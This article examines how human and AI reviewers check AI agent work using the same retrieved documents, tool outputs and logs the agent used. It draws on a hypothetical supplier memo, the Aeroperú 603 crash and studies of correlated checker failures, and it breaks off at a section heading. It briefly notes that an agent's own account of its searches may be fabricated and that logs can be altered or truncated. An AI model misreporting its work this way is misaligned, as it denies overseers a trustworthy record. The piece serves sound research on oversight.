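# Checking AI work from the same documents, search results and logs the AI used

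## What a reviewer of AI work is shown, and where errors can enter

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question from what it learned in training. For work that depends on private or recent facts, companies connect the model to outside sources such as document collections, web search engines and databases, and it writes its answer from what they return. A person often checks the answer before anyone acts on it, and tends to work from the same material the system had: the documents it found, its search results, the output of its tools and the log of its run.

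A careful reviewer can compare an AI's answer with its evidence and see where the answer departs from it. But if the evidence itself is wrong, the reviewer and the AI start from the same mistake, and it is much less clear what the reviewer can do about it. How much that matters depends on how the evidence reaches each of them and where the error enters.

### From question to answer

AI systems usually draw on documents through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a version that follows industry practice for their 2025 paper, *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Before any questions arrive, a program splits each document into passages called chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers.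 Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest. A second model re-sorts those chunks by relevance, and the top few go to the language model, which writes the answer.

The language model therefore receives only a handful of passages, its retrieved context, out of perhaps thousands of pages, and information it needs can be lost along the way. In one of the cases that Leung and colleagues collected, a user asked which platform a holiday company had launched in April 2019. The document had been split into chunks just after the sentence naming the platform. The retrieved chunk began "The launch of this user-friendly platform", and the system answered that the documents did not specify the platform. Another question was which of two defendants had the longer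 prison term. The retriever found the passage with the eight-year term, but the re-sorting step ranked it too low to pass on, and the system named the defendant with four years. It correctly added that its context did not mention the other defendant's term.

AI systems that search the web or run other programs are called agents. They work in a loop, choosing each step based on the last. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, a Claude model decides from the request whether to search and writes a query. Anthropic's servers return the results, and the model may search again several times before it writes an answer with citations. OpenAI's documentation says its reasoning models can also open a page and search within it. An agent can skip those steps. One fault listed in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) is relying on the short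 extracts in search results without opening the pages.

Other tools follow the same pattern. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance a supplier's name and a range of dates. An ordinary program runs the request and returns the tool output, which may be a number, a table or a test report. The model receives this output but not the database behind it. Sometimes the output is also filtered first. With recent versions of Claude's search tool, the model writes code to filter the search results, and only what the code keeps reaches the model's input.

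Meanwhile the software around the model keeps a log, the stored record of what the system fetched, ran, received and wrote.

### What reaches the reviewer

A reviewer normally gets the answer and its citations, and often the retrieved passages and the log. Retrieved context, tool outputs and logs count as shared evidence when both the system and its reviewer rely on them.

A reviewer may see less of the source material than the AI did. Anthropic's search tool attaches at most 150 characters of source text to each citation. The response also includes every result's address, title and date of last update, but the page text is encrypted, for the software to pass back to the model on the next turn. To read what the model read, a reviewer has to open the live web page, which may have changed since. When the model has filtered its results with code, a developer can choose to leave the raw results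 out of the response. OpenAI's inline citations show only the most relevant references. A separate, often longer list gives every address the model consulted, but the developer has to request it.

Logs also vary in what they record. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, defines fields for the search query, the retrieved documents, and the arguments and result of each tool call. It recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so a log can follow the recommendation without including any of the document's text.

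Seeing the passages an AI retrieved can determine whether a reviewer catches an error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow an estimate. Kumar and colleagues gave the reply alone to a second language model acting as judge, three times, and it found nothing wrong. But one of the passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and the judge flagged the reply once it had the passages. A human reader given only the reply would have had no better chance of catching the mistake, because nothing in its fluent, cautious wording reveals it.

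### A memo about a supplier

Suppose a pump manufacturer needs 60,000 castings between January and June, or 10,000 a month. In December it asks an AI agent for a memo on whether a supplier can deliver them. The agent retrieves passages from the supplier's annual report and three news articles, queries the manufacturer's order database, and concludes that the supplier can deliver.

The supplier's annual report gives its spare capacity as 6,000 castings a month, which is correct but well short of the order. Two of the news articles report that a second production line has started and adds another 6,000, which brings the total to 12,000 and makes the order look safe. But both articles repeat the same press release, which is wrong. The line will not start until the following autumn. The third article, by a reporter who interviewed the plant's union, covers a strike that ended last May with a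 one-year pay deal.

The database query returns 200 past orders, of which 192 (96%) were on time. It omits cancelled orders without any warning. The manufacturer had cancelled another 40 orders after the supplier missed the agreed date, so the supplier delivered 192 of 240 orders on time, or 80%.

Neither of these faults is unusual. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) defines a copy as a report that repeats an earlier one, whether word for word, with edits or in new wording, and independent reports as ones whose information was gathered separately. Besides press releases, copies come from news agencies, which sell stories to many outlets, and from papers with the same owner, which share stories. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. This is a lower bound because many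 of the matching articles were not in the sample.

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) use the term "evidence root" for the origin that several sources trace back to. Of 256 answers from a commercial search assistant, all of which had passed its correctness check, 33.2% cited several web addresses with the same root. The memo's second line has one piece of support when counted by roots. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) contains a similar case, in which ten news articles carry one company's explanation. The ten articles show how widely the explanation circulated, but they are not ten independent explanations.

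The query can easily lose cancelled orders in a join, the step that combines two tables. To compare promised dates with actual ones, a query might match each order to its delivery record and keep only the matches. A cancelled order has no delivery record, so it disappears from the total. *AskWise* (2026), a paper on turning plain questions into database queries, gives a small real example. One query counted friends for all 16 students in a database, while the reference queries used a stricter join and covered 14, because two students had no friendship on record. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) also describes queries that run without error but return the wrong result, some because a filter condition was missing or inverted.

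*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) uses "silent failure" for a tool call that appears to succeed but returns information that is incomplete or otherwise unfit for the task, with nothing to alert the user or the agent. In the paper's example, a service returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records".

### Evidence errors and reading errors

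The claims about the second production line and the 96% both came from evidence errors, which are mistakes in the shared evidence itself. The agent accurately reported what it received, but the press release was false and the query result was partial. Evidence can also be outdated or missing. If the annual report had included a note about a four-week shutdown in March on a page the retriever didn't return, that note would have been missing from the evidence for the memo.

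A reading error arises between the evidence and the answer, when the system misstates, invents or wrongly infers something. The memo also contains one of these. According to the memo, a two-year pay deal rules out another strike before the last delivery. But according to the article, the deal lasts only one year, so it expires in May, a month before the last delivery.

Researchers have divided reading errors into finer categories. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which covers AI research reports, includes claims that no source supports and citations that do not fully support the claim. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes invented facts, observations that the agent misread or dropped, and bad decisions made on adequate information. All three are reading errors as the term is used here. The paper puts faults in tools and in outside systems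 under separate headings, and those are mostly evidence errors.

The border is a little blurred. If the agent wrote the faulty database query, one could fairly blame it for the missing orders, and a passage that the re-sorting step discards is also the system's own doing. For review, both count as evidence errors because the mistake is already in the evidence when the model writes its answer. If the wrong number is in the tool output, a reviewer who compares the memo with that output will find that they agree, whatever caused the fault.

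Published lists of errors can leave out some of the places where errors enter. Leung and colleagues describe sixteen types, from bad chunking to faulty arithmetic, but expressly exclude faults in the document collection, so their list doesn't cover a false press release.

### Grounded is not the same as true

A sentence is grounded when the supplied evidence supports it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes this from correctness, since an answer can be correct without being grounded, or grounded but wrong because the source is wrong. Tests of grounding often exclude truth on purpose. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the judging model is instructed to assess only whether the source document supports a statement, and its instructions include the line "Do not use outside knowledge". Without this rule, a judge could rely on its own knowledge and accept a plausible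 detail that the source never contained. But the rule also means that a statement supported by a false source passes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure, which they say covers grounding quality and not factual correctness.

Five sentences from the memo show that a sentence can have one of the two properties without the other. The last is about ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. The model supplied that sentence from its training, and it happens to be right.

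| Sentence in the memo | Grounded? | True? | What a reader of the shared evidence could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has spare capacity of 6,000 castings a month. | Yes | Yes | The annual report supports it |
| A second line is running and adds 6,000 a month, as two newspapers report. | Yes | No | Both articles may rest on one press release |
| The supplier delivered 96% of our past orders on time. | Yes | No, 80% | Nothing, unless the log holds the text of the query |
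| A two-year pay deal rules out a strike before the last delivery. | No | No | The article gives one year |
| The supplier holds an ISO 9001 certificate. | No | Yes | No passage mentions a certificate |

The error about the pay deal is easy to catch by reading the third article as far as the terms. The claim about the certificate is also easy to flag, but the shared evidence doesn't show whether the supplier has one, so a strict reviewer may well delete a true sentence.

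A reviewer might catch part of the error about the second production line. If the two newspaper articles share a quotation from the supplier's sales director and some of the same phrasing, a careful reviewer can infer a common origin and count them as one source. This matters because the memo relies on the two newspapers agreeing. But the reviewer would still have only a company's announcement, with no evidence that the line is idle. If one newspaper had thoroughly reworded the release, there wouldn't be even a hint of a common origin.

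The error in the delivery record is the hardest to find. The tool output is two plausible numbers, 200 and 192, and the memo's arithmetic on them is right. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied a closely related fault, in which a data service ignores part of a request and returns a well-formed but wrong answer. They found silent faults of this or a similar kind in 11 of 15 public research services. They point out that because the response is consistent with itself, no check on the response alone can reveal the fault, and exposing it takes further queries.

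The reviewer's chance of catching the error depends on what the log recorded. If it includes the full query, someone who knows databases might look at the join and ask what happens to an order with no delivery. If the agent called a ready-made report by name, the log has only the name, the dates and the two numbers. A purchasing manager might still remember cancelling many orders from this supplier and find 96% odd, but that memory is not part of the shared evidence, and neither are the other references someone might later use to check the memo.

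## The view that reviewers are like pilots reading the same sensors

A reviewer who checks the supplier memo against everything the agent received will still approve an on-time record of 96%, when the true figure is 80%. That reviewer can be compared to a pilot whose instruments all rely on the same blocked sensor. The pilot can read each dial carefully and compare it with the others, but the dials will agree because they share the same fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. It happened to an airliner off Peru in 1996, and the cockpit recording lets a reader follow the flight almost minute by minute.

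### Aeroperú 603

Just after midnight on 2 October 1996, an Aeroperú Boeing 757 left Lima for Santiago, Chile, with 61 passengers and nine crew. Maintenance staff had repaired it after a bird strike and polished the lower front of the fuselage. They had put masking tape over the static ports, the small openings that sense outside air pressure, to keep polish out. This was normal procedure, but nobody removed the tape afterwards. In a case study of the crash that quotes the official report, the pilot James Albright writes that the ports were about 15 feet above the ground and that the tape matched the colour around them. The aircraft should have gone through a quality check and then from a duty supervisor to a line chief to the captain, but none of them noticed the tape.

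A pressure altimeter converts the air pressure at the static ports into a height. The airspeed indicator subtracts that same pressure from the pressure in a forward-facing tube, so the tape over the ports corrupted both altitude and speed. The 757 carried three sets of these instruments, one for each pilot and a standby. Peter Ladkin (1996), who collected the evidence on the accident as it came out, points out that all three sets had ports on the left side, where investigators found the tape. The crew could therefore learn very little by comparing the three sets.

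The pilots knew almost at once that something was wrong. At 00:42:12 the first officer, who was flying, said the altimeters had stuck, and about three minutes after take-off he declared an emergency. By then the altimeters were moving again and showing a believable climb, so the crew sensibly asked air traffic control for their height.

| Time | Controller's altitude | Controller's speed over the ground | In the cockpit |
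|---|---|---|---|
| 00:46 | 4,000 ft | | Altimeter at 4,000 ft |
| 00:47 | 7,000 ft | | Altimeter at 7,000 ft |
| 00:51 | 12,000 ft | 310 knots | Altimeter at 12,000 ft, airspeed 230 knots |
| 00:58 | 10,700 ft | 280 knots | Airspeed 350 knots |
| 01:01 | 10,000 ft | 220 knots | Altimeter at about 9,500 ft, stall and overspeed warnings together |
| 01:03 | 10,000 ft | | "Too low terrain" warning |
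| 01:10 | 9,700 ft | | Altimeter at 9,700 ft, "too low terrain" warning |

The controller's altitudes were bound to match the altimeters because they came from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers radar signals, and the transponder took them from the pressure instruments. His speeds, however, came from the aircraft's movement across the radar screen, which the tape could not affect. By 00:58 they were 70 knots below the cockpit's figure.

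The false airspeed reading set off an overspeed warning, so the captain cut the engines to idle and extended the speed brakes, which slowed the aircraft towards a stall. When a stall warning sounded, the captain called it "fictitious", but it was correct because it worked from vanes that measure the angle of the airflow.

At 01:02:44 the ground-proximity warning began, repeating "too low terrain" 22 times in 45 seconds. This system gets its height from the radar altimeter, which times the echo of a radio wave off the surface and doesn't use the static ports. According to SKYbrary's *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the official report, tests after the accident showed that the radar altimeters and the warning system were in working order. The first officer told the controller about the alarm and asked how it could sound at 10,000 feet, the altitude still shown on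 the controller's screen.

The warning came back at 01:10:17 and did not stop. One second later the controller gave the altitude as 9,700 feet. At 01:10:57 the left wing and engine hit the sea. The aircraft bounced a few hundred feet, rolled over and hit the water again 19 seconds later, killing everyone on board. The captain's instruments showed 9,500 feet and 450 knots, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*, but the true speed was about 260 knots.

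According to the investigators, the captain ignored the warning because he thought it was false, since it contradicted the altimeter, which the controller had corroborated several times. Other alarms had also reduced the crew's trust in the warnings. Two, about the rudder and the trim, had been going on and off since the first minutes, and the investigators described a chaos in which the pilots stopped paying attention to genuine warnings. Albright adds that the pilots, knowing they were over the sea, discounted a terrain warning, although it also sounds over water.

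According to the report, the main cause was that maintenance staff and crew failed to find the tape. The report also faults the captain for not following the procedure for ground-proximity alarms and not noticing the radar altimeters. It faults the first officer, who had voiced more doubts about descending, for not pressing those doubts harder.

### The flight and the memo

Both evidence errors in the supplier memo can be laid alongside the flight.

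| On the flight | The second production line | The on-time record |
|---|---|---|
| Taped static ports | The supplier's wrong press release | The query that drops cancelled orders |
| Altimeters | The first newspaper article | The figures 200 and 192 in the tool output |
| Controller's altitude | The second newspaper article | A reviewer who reads the same output in the log |
| Radar altimeter | Someone who has seen the idle line | The purchasing manager's memory of cancelled orders |

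The reviewer is in the same position as the controller. The agent's memo and the reviewer's signature both rest on one database result, though they look like two opinions about the supplier's punctuality to the director who has to approve the order. Psychologists and economists use the term correlation neglect for treating two pieces of information as separate confirmations when they rest on the same evidence.

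The accident's first lesson is that an outside source may repeat the same fault. The controller's altitude reading was wrong even though the controller was outside the aircraft. A useful check needs an independent reference, meaning a source that the fault being checked for would leave correct. The controller's speed reading was independent in this sense, but the altitude reading in the same radio message was not. A newspaper article can also mix the two kinds of source, for example by copying the supplier's claim about the new line from the press release and then including an interview that the reporter did in person.

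The second lesson is that people can dismiss a correct reference because the faulty ones agree with each other. The captain's reasoning was sensible, but he counted the controller's figure as a separate source when it was a copy of the altimeter's. Suppose that each of three sources is right nine times out of ten, that their errors are unrelated, and that a high and a low altitude are equally likely beforehand. If two sources show a high altitude and one shows a low one, the odds are nine to one that the aircraft is high, and it makes sense to go with the majority. But if one of those two is a copy of the other, there is only one independent source on each side, and the odds are even.

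The same thing could easily happen in an office. If the purchasing manager objects that 96% sounds high, a colleague can point to the memo, the log and the reviewer's approval, and the manager may well conclude that their own memory is wrong.

### Other crews, other controllers

Aeroperú 603 was an extreme case, at night and with alarms sounding for most of the flight. The same mistake also happens in much calmer conditions.

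In 2010 the pilot of a small Pilatus aircraft over France saw his two altimeters disagree by 2,000 feet and asked the controller to check his altitude. Unlike the controller in Lima, this one asked another agency for independent verification. SKYbrary's *Aircraft Altimeter Failure* (2022) explains that the agency was receiving the same broadcast from the same faulty instrument, so it confirmed the wrong altitude. Everyone then discounted the correct altimeter. The Pilatus passed an Airbus at an estimated 15 to 30 metres to the side and about 100 feet vertically. Automatic collision alarms on the ground and in the aircraft did not go off, because they also used the transponder's altitude.

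A Cessna business jet flying to Paris on 14 March 2025 came close to repeating the Peruvian accident. The pilots saw their altimeters disagree, and a controller confirmed the captain's reading of 18,000 feet, although satellite data put the aircraft at about 15,650 feet. According to the *Preliminary report concerning the Serious incident to the CESSNA Citation 525 CJ1* (2025) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the captain also tried to look up the satellite altitude but mistook a pressure altitude on the display for it. The crew decided that the co-pilot's altimeter was wrong and switched both displays to the captain's source.

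Later tests found the captain's source faulty and the co-pilot's within tolerance, though BEA had not ruled out an intermittent fault on that side too. By switching, the crew had removed the disagreement that was their best clue. When both displays showed 9,000 feet, the aircraft was at about 3,000 and still descending. The terrain warning sounded about 700 feet above the ground. This time the captain believed it, added power and flew by looking outside. The crew landed safely while the radar still showed the aircraft at 13,000 feet.

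Since 2010, French controllers have been under a directive to tell any crew in doubt about its altitude that air traffic control cannot settle the question by a cross-check. The two controllers who handled the Cessna's first request had read the directive but could not remember what was in it, and nothing in the pilot's tone worried them. After the terrain warning, a third controller remembered a training exercise from the year before and told the crew not to rely on his figure. Unlike the other two, he had a working knowledge of the figure's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it passed through on the way. After a similar incident in 2020, BEA had already recommended that every controller know how the altitude gets onto the screen.

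### How often two checkers miss the same fault

The accidents show that shared faults can happen. Reliability engineers can calculate how much these faults reduce reliability, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this calculation to audits of AI agents.

Take a mistake that could end up in a memo. The agent misses it if it leaves the mistake in, and the reviewer misses it by approving the memo anyway. Suppose each of them misses a given fault with probability p. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p × p, or p². If the misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always miss the same faults, the probability is

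p² + r·p(1 − p)

The added term is the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much they occur together. When r is 0, the term is 0 and the sum is p². When r is 1, the sum is p, the miss rate of the agent alone, so the reviewer catches none of the agent's misses.

When p is 10%, the agent and the reviewer both miss 1% of faults if r is 0, 5.5% if r is 0.5, and 10% if r is 1. Dividing the formula by p shows that the reviewer catches a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the faults the agent missed, which are the only ones left to find. That share is 90% when r is 0 and 45% when r is 0.5, so the reviewer becomes half as useful even with the same care and the same overall miss rate.

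A single value of r hides differences between errors, though. Whether a reviewer catches the memo's mistake about the pay deal depends on their own reading of the article, but anyone who works only from the tool output will miss the dropped orders, however careful they are.

The beta-factor model separates these two kinds of miss. It comes from the study of common-cause failures, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, nuclear engineers did much of the early work because such failures can undo the benefit of having spare equipment. The model divides a component's failures into individual and common-cause ones, and beta is the share that are common-cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of reliability-software documentation, states the central assumption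 that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails.

Suppose again that each checker misses 100 faults in 1,000, and that beta is 0.5. Then 50 of the 100 misses have a common cause, and every checker who shares that cause misses the same 50. Each checker also misses 50 of the remaining 950 faults individually. The agent and one reviewer together let through about 53 faults, made up of the 50 shared misses and about 3 that both happen to miss. A second reviewer of the same evidence brings this down to about 50, and a hundred more cannot take it any lower. One checker whose misses were unrelated to the agent's would do better than all of them, because only 10 faults would get through. This is Ghanem and Al-Bander's main point about headcount.

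The right value of beta isn't obvious. Ghanem and Al-Bander start from a published result in which nine AI judges, built on seven families of model, carried about as much information as two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44 and, with p at 10%, a beta of about 0.46, which they note is the highest beta consistent with the result. For comparison, the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives a beta of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of deliberately different design. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe applying the judges' result to auditing as indicative, since the judges were scoring text and not auditing anything. The rest of their figures follow from values they chose for their model. None of this work measured human reviewers using a log.

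A human does not share a model with the agent, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a person who redoes a check as sharing none of the agent's software. But they also consider a simple, hand-written checking program that reads the same records through the same connection as the agent. The program contains no AI, yet it is still affected by the connection's faults. A person reading the tool output in a log seems to be in the same position with respect to the cancelled orders, unlike someone who went back to the order files.

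### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers developed N-version programming in the hope that people working separately would make unrelated mistakes. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority answer.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in an experiment first presented in 1985. They ran 27 versions of a program, written separately at two universities, through a million tests. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than if their failures had been unrelated. When supporters of multi-version programming attacked the paper, Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms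 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only the hypothesis that failures are statistically independent.

Later theorists explained the result by difficulty. Some inputs are harder than others, so capable people working separately will make mistakes on the same ones. The agent's and reviewer's errors would therefore still be correlated even if the reviewer had completely separate evidence. A confusingly worded pay deal, for example, can mislead both. Shared evidence adds to this correlation. Knight and Leveson's programmers converged on the same failures by accident, but a reviewer who is given the agent's tool output is set up to receive any errors in it.

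According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started trying N-version programming again because language models have made extra versions of a program so cheap. A company could similarly have five agents each write a version of a memo, but if all five use the same order query, all five will report 96%.

### Who could have altered the record

The arithmetic so far assumes that the log is an accurate copy of what the agent received. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat whether it is as a separate question, and grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it undetected.

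| Grade | Kind of record | Alterations that a checker could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | None |
| 1 | Logs that the AI provider controls | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed records in a log whose fingerprint an outside party holds | Also later changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 3 | Records made inside protected hardware that proves which code was running | Also records that the provider invented before logging them |

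Even grade 3 depends on nobody having compromised the protected hardware. Most of what a reviewer of the supplier memo would see, such as an ordinary log of queries and results, is grade 1 at best. A reviewer who relies only on the agent's summary of its searches is at grade 0. That is a worse position than the pilots were in, because the summary may be fabricated, which nobody suspected of the altimeter readings.

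The grades do not show whether an authentic record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander state this explicitly, citing a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of each page. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the company's own tool. Each of those truncated readings could carry a valid signature and reach grade 3, but it would be evidence only about the part of the page before the cut.

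The memo's on-time record has the same weakness. Even the best-protected log would prove only that the database returned 200 orders, 192 of them on time. The 40 cancelled orders would still be missing. Likewise, a perfectly preserved recording of the captain's altimeter shows 9,500 feet at the moment of impact.

For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to also state its scope: whether the reading finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why. A line in the memo saying "orders with a delivery record" would have given the reviewer something to ask about. But whoever wrote that line would have had to describe what the query actually did. If they believed it covered all orders, they would have written that instead.

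### Limits of the comparison

Review from shared evidence can still be useful, even if the comparison with the pilots is right. As long as r is below 1, the formula gives a lower figure with a reviewer than without one. In the example with a beta of 0.5, the first reviewer cut the number of faults that got through from 100 to 53, but the next reviewer of the same evidence added almost nothing.

Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers could still use N-version programming, but should do so with care and include dependent errors when they calculate its reliability. According to teaching slides from the University of Washington, extra versions may bring an additive benefit, but not a multiplicative one. So a manager can't assume that two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1%, because they may miss the same errors.

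The gain comes mainly from catching reading errors such as the one about the pay deal, where the evidence is sound. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch them. The pilots had some sound instruments too. At 01:06 the first officer remarked that the artificial horizons, which show whether the aircraft is level, were the only thing working properly. An office reviewer also has advantages that the pilots lacked, such as more time. The crew had under half an hour, and a stall warning sounded for part of it. A reviewer who doubts the 96% can leave the memo until the next morning and telephone the purchasing department.

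The comparison therefore applies only to faults in the shared evidence. If the press release is wrong or the query drops orders, a reviewer who stays within that evidence is likely to approve the result, and the approval should not raise anyone's confidence in that figure. It may even make people less likely to catch the fault later, if they treat the signature as the controller's "correct" and stop listening to the purchasing manager.

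## The view that reading the AI's own evidence is a real check

If a first officer reads the altimeter aloud as 9,000 feet when the needle points to 6,000, the captain can catch the mistake by looking at the same dial. It doesn't matter that both pilots depend on one instrument, because the instrument is right and the first officer misread it.

Defenders of review from shared evidence think much of the checking of AI work is like this. The agent behind the supplier memo had the article about the pay deal but wrote two years where the article said one. A reviewer needs the article to catch that, unless they already know the terms of the deal. Independent references may not help much, because a buyer who calls the supplier to ask about the second production line has no reason to bring up a pay deal that the memo presents as settled.

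### Why the answer alone is not enough

A skilled reviewer needs the evidence as much as an unskilled one does. Kumar and colleagues argue this using the case of the second-floor extension, in which the system replied that it could not estimate the cost. That reply would have been correct if the system's passages had contained no cost information. A reviewer who has only the reply must give the same verdict whether or not they did, so the verdict will be wrong in one of the two situations. Kumar and colleagues connect this to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that no processing of a signal can recover information the signal doesn't carry. General knowledge can make up for some of the missing evidence, but unreliably.

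They published their measurements in October 2026. Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, assessed the same material with and without its source, under otherwise identical instructions. One test used 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing earns 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

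In a second test, the judges had to quote the faulty words in answers where people had already marked any errors. When an answer had no errors, judges without the source flagged 73% to 80% of its text. Judges with the source flagged 25% to 57%, which is much better but still a lot of false alarms.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to help one judge without showing it the source, by adding a program that looks for contradictions within the answer. The judge raised fewer false alarms, but the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%. The answers were internally consistent even where they contradicted their sources. An office reviewer who reads a memo for plausibility and consistency does much the same check as that program, and will probably miss the same kinds of errors.

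### 162 people and three kinds of help

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran a similar experiment in which the judges were 162 members of the public rather than programs. Each person checked 15 short answers that an AI had written about three popular-science articles on threatened animals. The answers covered where the study took place, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

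The AI's real answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones and mixed them in at an average rate of 30%. One article described a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a large grouse. One wrong answer placed the study in Alberta, and another replaced its motion-activated cameras with drones.

The researchers split the participants into three groups of 54 and gave each a different aid. Only the first group could open the full article. The second saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer. The third saw an explanation by an AI instructed to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

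| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Share of wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Share of right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the two above them. Out of every 100 answers the article group judged, 30 were wrong. The group judged 85.7 correctly (right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected) and accepted 71.5 (right answers accepted plus wrong answers accepted). The difference, 14.2, is the number of wrong answers it rejected minus the number it accepted. Those two numbers add up to 30, so the group rejected about 22 wrong answers and accepted about 8.

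Most of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which was similar across the three groups, with differences that could be chance. Seven in ten answers were right, so a person who accepted every answer without looking would have scored 70%. The group with the AI explanation came closest to doing that. It accepted more than half of the wrong answers, significantly more than either of the other groups, yet its members were as confident in their judgments as everyone else. They also trusted the AI more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 in the article group and 4.3 in the passage group.

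Irons and colleagues explain the difference using older research on automation. Automation that gathers information tends to help people, while automation that recommends a decision makes them less likely to notice its errors. Retrieved passages leave the judgment to the reader, whereas the AI's explanation already included one.

The passage group did well at catching errors but rejected about one right answer in six. Irons and colleagues speculate that people leaned towards rejection when the three paragraphs didn't settle the matter. Rejecting a right answer does little harm if someone looks at it again, but much more if the reviewer simply deletes it.

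### Answers that draw on the whole source

The type of answer mattered too. The three aids led to similar accuracy on a study's location and the technology it used, which are short facts that appear in one place. The three groups combined were less accurate on the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions, which were lists or summaries that Irons and colleagues call synthesized answers. On these, people with the full article did significantly better than people with the explanation. They also did better than people with the three passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

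The way the researchers chose the passages may partly explain this. The search program matched paragraphs to the words of the AI's answer, so a list of threats that mentioned pine martens and spring weather would bring up paragraphs about those two. If the list left out a third threat, the search would be less likely to find the paragraph about it. A reviewer can use such passages to check whether each item on the list is right, but not whether the list is complete.

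The results for AI judges are similar. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors that it found with the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. Those were errors in what an answer stated. Most reviewers won't need to read a whole annual report to check a sentence about spare capacity if someone has picked the right page. But the memo also contains a judgment about whether there are any obstacles to delivery, and checking that judgment takes more than the pages the memo cites.

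### Passages against explanations in 2023

An experiment had already shown the danger of relying on an AI's explanation three years earlier. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were false. One group saw only the claim. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw a short verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had written from those paragraphs.

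On average, people judged 73% of claims correctly with the passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% for people who had neither. Using the explanation was faster, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half. However, GPT-3.5 was wrong about 22% of the claims. On those, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation and got 43% right, so seeing the evidence did not fully protect them from a wrong explanation.

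People who had only the passages were right on 54% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. This result counts most against the view that reading the evidence is a real check, because it is barely better than guessing. Si and colleagues think these claims may simply have been harder, which would mean that the people and the model failed on the same ones, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Each group had only 16 people, and the claims were designed to deceive. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where the wrong answers were often plainly wrong, people with the passages caught about four out of five. The catch rate in ordinary office work presumably depends on how subtle the mistakes are.

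### Whether reviewers open the evidence

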